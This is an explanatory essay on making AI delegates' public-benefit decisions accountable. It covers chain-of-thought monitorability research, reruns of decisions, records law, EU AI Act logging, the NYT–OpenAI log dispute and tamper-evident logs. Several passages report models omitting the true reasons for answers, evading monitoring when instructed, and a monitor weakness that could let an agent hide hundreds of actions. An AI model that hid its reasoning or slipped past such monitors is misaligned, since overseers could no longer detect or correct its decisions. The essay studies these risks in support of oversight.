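METR then gave the reasoning to another model, OpenAI's o3, without telling it whether there had been a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. These are good results, but when misconduct is rare, most flags can still be false alarms. Suppose a county checks 10,000 heating-grant decisions, 100 of which depend on an improper factor. A detector this accurate would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. The county would have far fewer files to read, about 475 instead of 10,000, but roughly four in five of the flagged decisions would be proper.

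METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make models use the clues at all, and the prompt may also have encouraged them to mention the clues. METR's results held up against modest attempts to make models disguise their reasoning.

A Google DeepMind team led by Scott Emmons made a similar argument in 2025. As Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) explain in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, the team contrasted two uses of a chain of thought. A model may already have settled on an answer, in which case the text is a justification and may omit the true reason. But if the model cannot reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps, the text must contain at least some of what produced the answer.

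The original experiment covered only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues repeated it on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. With simple hints, the result was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 points for two of the other models. With hints that required a calculation, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, which the researchers had tested with a different type of hard hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always said so.

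Models differ in which tasks they need to write out their reasoning for. On multiplication of large numbers, GPT-5.5 was 44 to 56 percentage points more accurate when it could write out its reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.8 was at most 12 points more accurate. A county that replaced one model with another could lose this protection even if it changed nothing else. Models in the study also tended to write out their working when they did not need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

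The evidence gives the most reason to trust the recorded reasoning behind elaborate plans, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which agents could hardly have carried out without writing a great deal. It gives less reason to trust the recorded reasoning behind the heating grant decision. Adding $150 to $2,310 is easy, and an agent may need no written working to decide that overtime counts as regular income. A bias against a postcode would not need any either. Many routine official decisions are like this, so the recorded reasoning may be least dependable in the work that agencies most want to automate.

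### Keeping the reasoning readable

Many safety researchers value chains of thought despite these faults. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues argue that overseers can read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They admit that some misbehaviour will escape notice. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

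Developers have begun to measure this property, which researchers call monitorability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks, though the method does not test models that are trying to evade a reader. OpenAI published its own measurements in December 2025 and found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning generally did better than one with access only to its actions.

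In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reported that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

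OpenAI also found that telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*. The effect resembles the conformity economists found among Federal Reserve officials, although a model may shorten its reasoning for quite different reasons.

People disagree about why monitorability fell. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a design change that lets the model compute for longer before it writes each token, so more of the work can happen between tokens, where a log of the text doesn't capture it. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, who worked at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the decline to greater capability instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called press reports about the design confused but did not deny them. Constantin (2026)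 points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-authored, with Korbak, the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Both explanations weaken the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning, because a model can do more without writing if it is more capable or computes for longer between tokens. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. If that happened, a county could store every token its delegate produced and still get less explanation of the delegate's decisions with each new version.

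### The standard for human officials

People also give mistaken accounts of their own decisions. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

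This is close to the hint experiment, in that the researchers knew of a cause they had arranged and the explanations left it out. The shoppers seem to have guessed at a plausible reason for choosing stockings, much as an outsider might have, and were probably not lying.

Officials also often write their reasons after deciding. A police officer writes her report after using force, sometimes after watching video of the incident. A caseworker may distrust an applicant within a minute, refuse the grant and then look for a rule that supports the refusal. She will record that rule in the file and may sincerely believe it was why she refused.

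A hearing officer reviewing a caseworker's decision checks whether the facts are right and whether the rule supports the result. He does not make the caseworker prove that her note describes how she actually reached it. It can therefore seem unfair to expect an AI delegate's record to contain the true cause of its decision. Holding the delegate to this stricter test could lead a county to reject it and keep human decisions that are worse and no better explained.

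But some differences between the two cases justify asking more of the delegate. A hearing officer can question the caseworker, compare her answers with those of colleagues and notice if she changes her story. Her bias would affect the applications she handles, whereas one delegate may decide every application in the county, so a hidden bias would affect them all. The delegate's reasoning may also be longer and more fluent than her note, which could make readers trust it more than the evidence warrants.

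For a single appeal, the human standard seems reasonable, because the applicant mainly needs a correct decision and a reason she can challenge. Before a county lets a delegate decide thousands of cases, it should also test whether the stated reasons predict the delegate's decisions. It can do this by rerunning cases without the overtime or with another postcode, without having to establish what happened inside the model. This test would be hard to run on a caseworker, who would recognise the file the second time.

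### Running the decision again

To run this test on a past decision, the county needs the same version of the model as well as the log, because an update can change the model's answers even if the product keeps its name. The settings must also match, including the limit on how long the model may reason and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The standing instructions, the prompt and the list of available tools must be the same too.

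The surrounding data are harder to preserve. The wage database may have changed since the delegate consulted it. A reviewer rerunning the decision can supply the stored results instead of querying the database again. But if she changes the postcode, the delegate may look up something it didn't request the first time, and the log will have no result for it. The county would need a copy of the database from the day of the original lookup. It would also have to block real actions, or each rerun might send the applicant another letter.

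The same system can make a different decision when given the same input, because it usually picks each token partly at random. An early difference in wording can change the rest of the reasoning. Storing the random numbers, or the "seed" that generates them, helps to reproduce a decision, if the supplier allows it.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the system pick the most probable token every time, but the probabilities it computes can still differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A company's servers may process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny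 difference can change which one the system picks.

A reviewer has to compare many runs to tell whether a detail such as the applicant's postcode affected the decision. Suppose the delegate refuses the application 95% of the time with the real postcode and 60% of the time with another. If she runs each version once, there is a 57% chance (0.95 × 0.6) that she will see two refusals and conclude that the postcode made no difference. If she runs each version 200 times, she can expect about 190 refusals with the real postcode and 120 with the other. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points.

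The reviewer can also alter the reasoning. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended heavily on the task. In the heating-grant case, the reviewer could stop the text just before the passage on overtime and make the delegate decide there. If the delegate still refused nearly every time, the passage would probably be justifying a decision it had effectively already made.

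None of this is possible if the supplier has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A newer model can check whether the refusal was correct, but its answers are poor evidence of why the old one refused.

Reruns may also show that the outcome was partly chance. If the unchanged application were refused in 60% of runs and granted in 40%, the log would still contain one confident explanation for the refusal. A county could look for such cases before sending decision letters by running each application several times and passing those with mixed results to a caseworker.

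## Who may see records that companies hold

A reviewer can rerun an AI delegate's decision only if she has the log and can use the model, and a company often holds both. Access is even harder for an applicant or a reporter, who would have to ask the county for records that its supplier may never have handed over.

Two law professors, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, tested how much the public can learn in this position. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they sent 42 public-records requests to state and local bodies in 23 states. The requests concerned six programs that made predictions for government, such as which defendants would miss their court dates or which children were at risk of abuse. The professors wanted to know what policy choices each program contained and whether it worked well and fairly, but in almost every case they could not tell from the replies.

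Some agencies cited the supplier's trade secrets, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a bigger obstacle was how little many agencies had to release. These agencies had not written down what they wanted the program to achieve or how they had tested it, and suppliers had not told them how it was built. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which owned its program for screening reports of child neglect, was far more forthcoming. The professors thought requesters could usually do without the code if agencies kept better records of a program's purpose, data and results.

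An AI delegate that logs everything would fill part of this gap, since every decision would leave a record that people could request. But the log would begin on the delegate's first day, so nobody could learn from it why the county bought the delegate, how many mistaken refusals the county was prepared to accept, or whether anyone had tested the delegate on past applications.

### Oversight that does not wait for a request

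*Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) defends public-records law against scholars who had dismissed it as a way to learn about automated decisions. They thought disclosure was useless, because few people can read code, and often illegal, because the code is a trade secret. Bloch-Wehba points out that people challenging automated decisions about health care, teaching jobs and welfare had repeatedly obtained key information about how the systems worked by arguing that due process required it. But these people are often poor and each has to bring her own case, while a newspaper can use a public-records law to request information on everyone's behalf.

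In her later essay for the Knight Institute, she is less confident in requests. Suppliers often license a program to an agency and keep control of the code, so the code may not count as an agency record. Some agencies also promise in the contract not to treat it as one. If the agency controls the material, the supplier can invoke the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information, which the Supreme Court widened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Lower courts had generally asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that the exemption covers information a company normally keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too.

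Records requests also tend to come after the damage. Indiana privatised and automated its welfare applications in 2007, and more than a million denials followed, many of them mistaken. Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Bloch-Wehba argues that the public should have a say in whether government uses such systems at all, so oversight should start before the purchase and continue afterwards. Under a 2020 law in Washington State, an agency that wants to use facial recognition must first write an "accountability report", take public comments and hold at least three community meetings. Bloch-Wehba also wants governments to consider whether a supplier relies on trade secrecy when they compare bids, and to make suppliers publish critical information about how their products work. Helsinki and Amsterdam already run public registers of AI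 systems in use.

Bloch-Wehba discusses a proposal by the law professors David Engstrom and Daniel Ho that would produce evidence no log contains. The county would have its caseworkers and the delegate separately decide the same random sample of heating-grant applications, then compare the results. Bloch-Wehba suggests publishing the comparison for comment. She doubts that an agency convinced of AI's savings would look hard for problems, and she thinks many local governments lack the necessary skills.

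Public meetings and registers describe a system in general, so they would not help an applicant learn why the delegate refused her. They may do most for access before the county signs the contract, when it can still insist on receiving the logs. Under North Carolina law, as *Gray Media* showed, a contractual right to obtain the data may be enough to make the data subject to a records request.

Oversight bodies also need powers of their own. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to advise on automated decisions, but the city would not tell it which systems were in use. Bunnell (2021) proposes an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission for a state or city, designed to keep up with new technology and resist capture by the companies it oversees.

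### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as "high-risk". These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, so a European city that used the heating-grant delegate would almost certainly have to comply. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, in this case the city.

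| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them |
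| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to a person it affects, if she asks |

Article 12 mostly sets out the purposes that logs must serve, which are helping people to spot risks, notice major changes to the system and monitor it in use. The Act lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a benefits system and does not mention a chain of thought, so a provider could argue that inputs, outputs and times are enough.

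*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good technical log is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what. In the heating-grant case, a log might record that a caseworker approved the refusal but not that she thought a colleague had already checked the overtime.

The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. *Record keeping*, a compliance guide, describes the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Both duties cover only logs that the party controls, so if the delegate runs on the supplier's servers, the city may have no logs to keep. An applicant whose appeal takes eight months might find that the supplier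 has already deleted the log. She would then have to show that six months was too short for a system that decides benefits.

Under Article 21, officials of a competent authority, such as the national regulator, can demand the provider's logs, but they must keep what they learn confidential. The applicant has her own right under Article 86 (text in RGPD's *Article 86*) to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

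The consumer group BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants these explanations to be full enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. The city might write only that overtime took her income over the limit. To check whether that was the real reason, the applicant would need the log and a way to rerun the decision, but Article 86 does not entitle her to either.

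The Act gives the wider public no right to the logs, though a country's own freedom-of-information law might cover a copy that the city holds, subject to exemptions for personal data. The Act relies instead on regulators, who can question a company and fine it. These powers are closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a right to request documents is, provided the regulator has enough staff to read the records it can demand.

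None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as benefits decisions. For AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028. The European Commission's *Article 86* page uses a consolidated text of the Act, dated July 27, 2026, that incorporates the amendments.

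### Twenty million conversations

A court can order a company to hand over records that neither regulators nor the public has a right to see. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copyright infringement, claiming that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. The case now combines 16 lawsuits by newspapers and authors.

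The plaintiffs wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written for its users, but OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most personal accounts, including chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

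According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the plaintiffs then asked for 120 million logs but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which the company called "surely more than enough". In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the logs for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

Wang rejected this in November. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which in American copyright law permits some uses without the owner's consent. One test is whether the use damages the market for the original. Wang reasoned that conversations containing no copied articles were relevant too, because they could show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for the news. The broader sample also helps in estimating how often copying happens, since someone who sees only the conversations with copied text can't tell whether they are one in ten or one in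 a million.

OpenAI's objection was about the people who had typed the conversations. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, a French news report, the company argued that each log held an entire conversation rather than one question and answer. It compared this to listening to a whole private discussion instead of a five-second clip.

Stein upheld Wang's ruling on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing court order restricted what the plaintiffs' lawyers could do with the material. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily.

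People can still be identified from records after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, replacing each name with a number. New York Times reporters soon used the places and surnames in one customer's searches to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Whole conversations often contain far more information than searches do. In the OpenAI case, however, the logs go to lawyers under a court's restrictions rather than onto the internet.

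The heating-grant applicant has a stronger claim to privacy than a ChatGPT user because she has to hand over her payslips to get the grant. Her file may also name her landlord, her doctor or the relative who stays with her when work is scarce. A more complete record of the delegate's work exposes more about people who never had any power over the decision.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI in the dispute over the logs, accusing it of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles in its training data and ChatGPT's output (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The sanctions could bar it from using the 20-million-conversation sample in its own defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights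 Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of November 2, publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, in which the judge may decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The plaintiffs could afford a long lawsuit, and they still needed two years to win the right to a sample. A household denied a heating grant could hardly do the same. Whatever the lawyers find in the conversations will stay confidential unless it becomes part of the public evidence. But the judges could compel OpenAI to keep records it meant to delete and to produce a broad sample it no longer wanted to give. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such power and depended on terms that OpenAI accepted.

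### Showing that nobody has changed the log

The accusation that OpenAI deleted logs would be easier to settle if outsiders could check whether any were deleted. Engineers can build logs that allow this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, there is no known practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

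In a hash chain, the computer calculates each new hash from the new log entry and the previous hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the delegate in the heating-grant case wrongly used last winter's income limit of $2,300, and an official later changes the log to show the correct limit of $2,400.

| Log entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
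|---|---|---|
| Income limit: 2,300, later changed to 2,400 | 300 | 400 |
| Wages: 2,310 | 410 | 110 |
| Overtime: 150 | 020 | 920 |

The official changed only the first entry, but the last hash went from 020 to 920. If an outsider wrote down 020 on the day of the decision, she can tell that something in the log has changed. A forger could defeat this toy version quickly because it has only a thousand possible hashes. Real hash functions commonly have 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number.

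To check one entry against the end of a long chain, an outsider would have to recalculate every later step. Checking it with a Merkle tree is much faster. With eight log entries, A to H, the computer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which the operator publishes.

If the applicant has entry C, she can check that it belongs to the log using only the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E, F, G and H. She hashes C and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the published root, C was in the log when the operator published that root.

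A proof for one entry among eight needs three hashes, and each doubling of the number of entries adds one more. A proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, which would fit in a square barcode on the refusal letter. The applicant learns nothing about the other cases, provided the operator adds random characters to each entry before hashing it. Without those characters, someone could guess a short entry, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

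The operator must publish the root somewhere the operator can't later change it, and everyone must see the same root. In 1995 the American company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' document records in the New York Times classifieds. To hide a change to an old record, someone would have had to alter the newspaper in every library that kept it.

Hash chains and hash trees cannot show that an entry was false when the computer wrote it. If a delegate's chain of thought omits the postcode that caused a refusal, the hash will preserve the omission. Hashes also cannot show that an event was never logged, because every calculation will still come out correctly.

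Rules can reduce the problem of missing entries, however. Major web browsers reject many websites' security certificates unless there is evidence that the issuer submitted them to public logs built as Merkle trees, so a certificate that skips the logs is of little use. A county could likewise provide that a refusal has no effect unless the letter carries a valid proof that the refusal was logged. The delegate could still take unlogged steps before reaching its decision.

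### Outside copies, levels of access and delay

A published root shows when someone has altered or deleted an entry but does not restore it. Restoring it requires a copy held by someone other than the operator. A state archive, an auditor or a court could receive the county's logs each night, so that a copy would survive if the supplier deleted its own or went bankrupt. The copy would give thieves another target, so the county could encrypt it and split the key between two bodies, so that neither could open the logs alone.

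An outside copy of the log is not enough to rerun decisions, because that also requires the model. A supplier would resist depositing its model with a county archive, and anyone who stole the model could sell or misuse it. A more realistic contract would require the supplier to keep each version of the model available for testing until the time for appeals has passed.

Complete records conflict less with privacy if different people can see different parts of them. A county might set up access to the heating-grant logs as follows.

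| Who | What she could see |
|---|---|
| Applicant | The full record of her own case, apart from other people's private details |
| Hearing officer | The same record, and the results of reruns with changed facts |
| Auditor | Every log and the model, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Researcher | A random sample without names, on a computer that the county controls |
| Anyone | The standing instructions, each change to them, the number of refusals by area, and the auditor's reports |

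Publishing the standing instructions would not reduce applicants' privacy and could reveal a bias that affected everyone. The county might object that people would use the instructions to evade its fraud checks. It could withhold the passages about those checks and let the auditor confirm that they contain nothing else. The arrangement would fail if the county could decide case by case what counted as private, so an outside body should settle disputes about that.

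Delayed publication is less useful here than at the Federal Reserve, which publishes its transcripts after five years. Market-sensitive advice goes out of date, but an applicant's medical condition may be just as private five years later. Delay would suit the withheld fraud checks, which the county could publish once it had replaced them. It would also mean keeping records for much longer than the EU's six months. The retention rules for officials' prompts need attention too, since they can let people delete prompts soon after a decision.

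### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies also hold records that no customer receives, including training data, tests of unreleased models and the logs of agents working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later.

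On September 29, President Trump presented a voluntary White House accord that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had signed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their systems and have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

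A trial at OpenAI had already given some evidence of what evaluators could do with inside access. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher there from July 21 to August 11, separately from their Hugging Face investigation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. An agent could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored, and a reader of the resulting records might not have known that anything was missing.

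OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. This restriction made the terms worse than in some of their earlier work.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but a critical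 report could put Accenture's other income at risk.

By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR could use AI readers again, but they might introduce errors, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation.

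Sources told Reuters that as late as October 5 OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts. The companies have a legitimate concern, because an evaluator who works at one of them could carry its methods to a rival. But the details they most want to protect, such as how they trained a model, may be the ones readers need to judge its risks.

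Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had co-written the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

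On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

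Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He seems right, since evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The disclosure terms are still better than those of the summer trial, because readers can learn where OpenAI withheld evidence. The evaluators can question the company and publish a judgement, but they can't impose a penalty or force it to renew their access.

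Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. This matters to anyone buying an AI delegate, and a county cannot find it out from its own logs. But OpenAI's first assessments concern models in training and in use inside the company, so the county would still need its own auditor to check whether the heating-grant delegate was treating applicants fairly.
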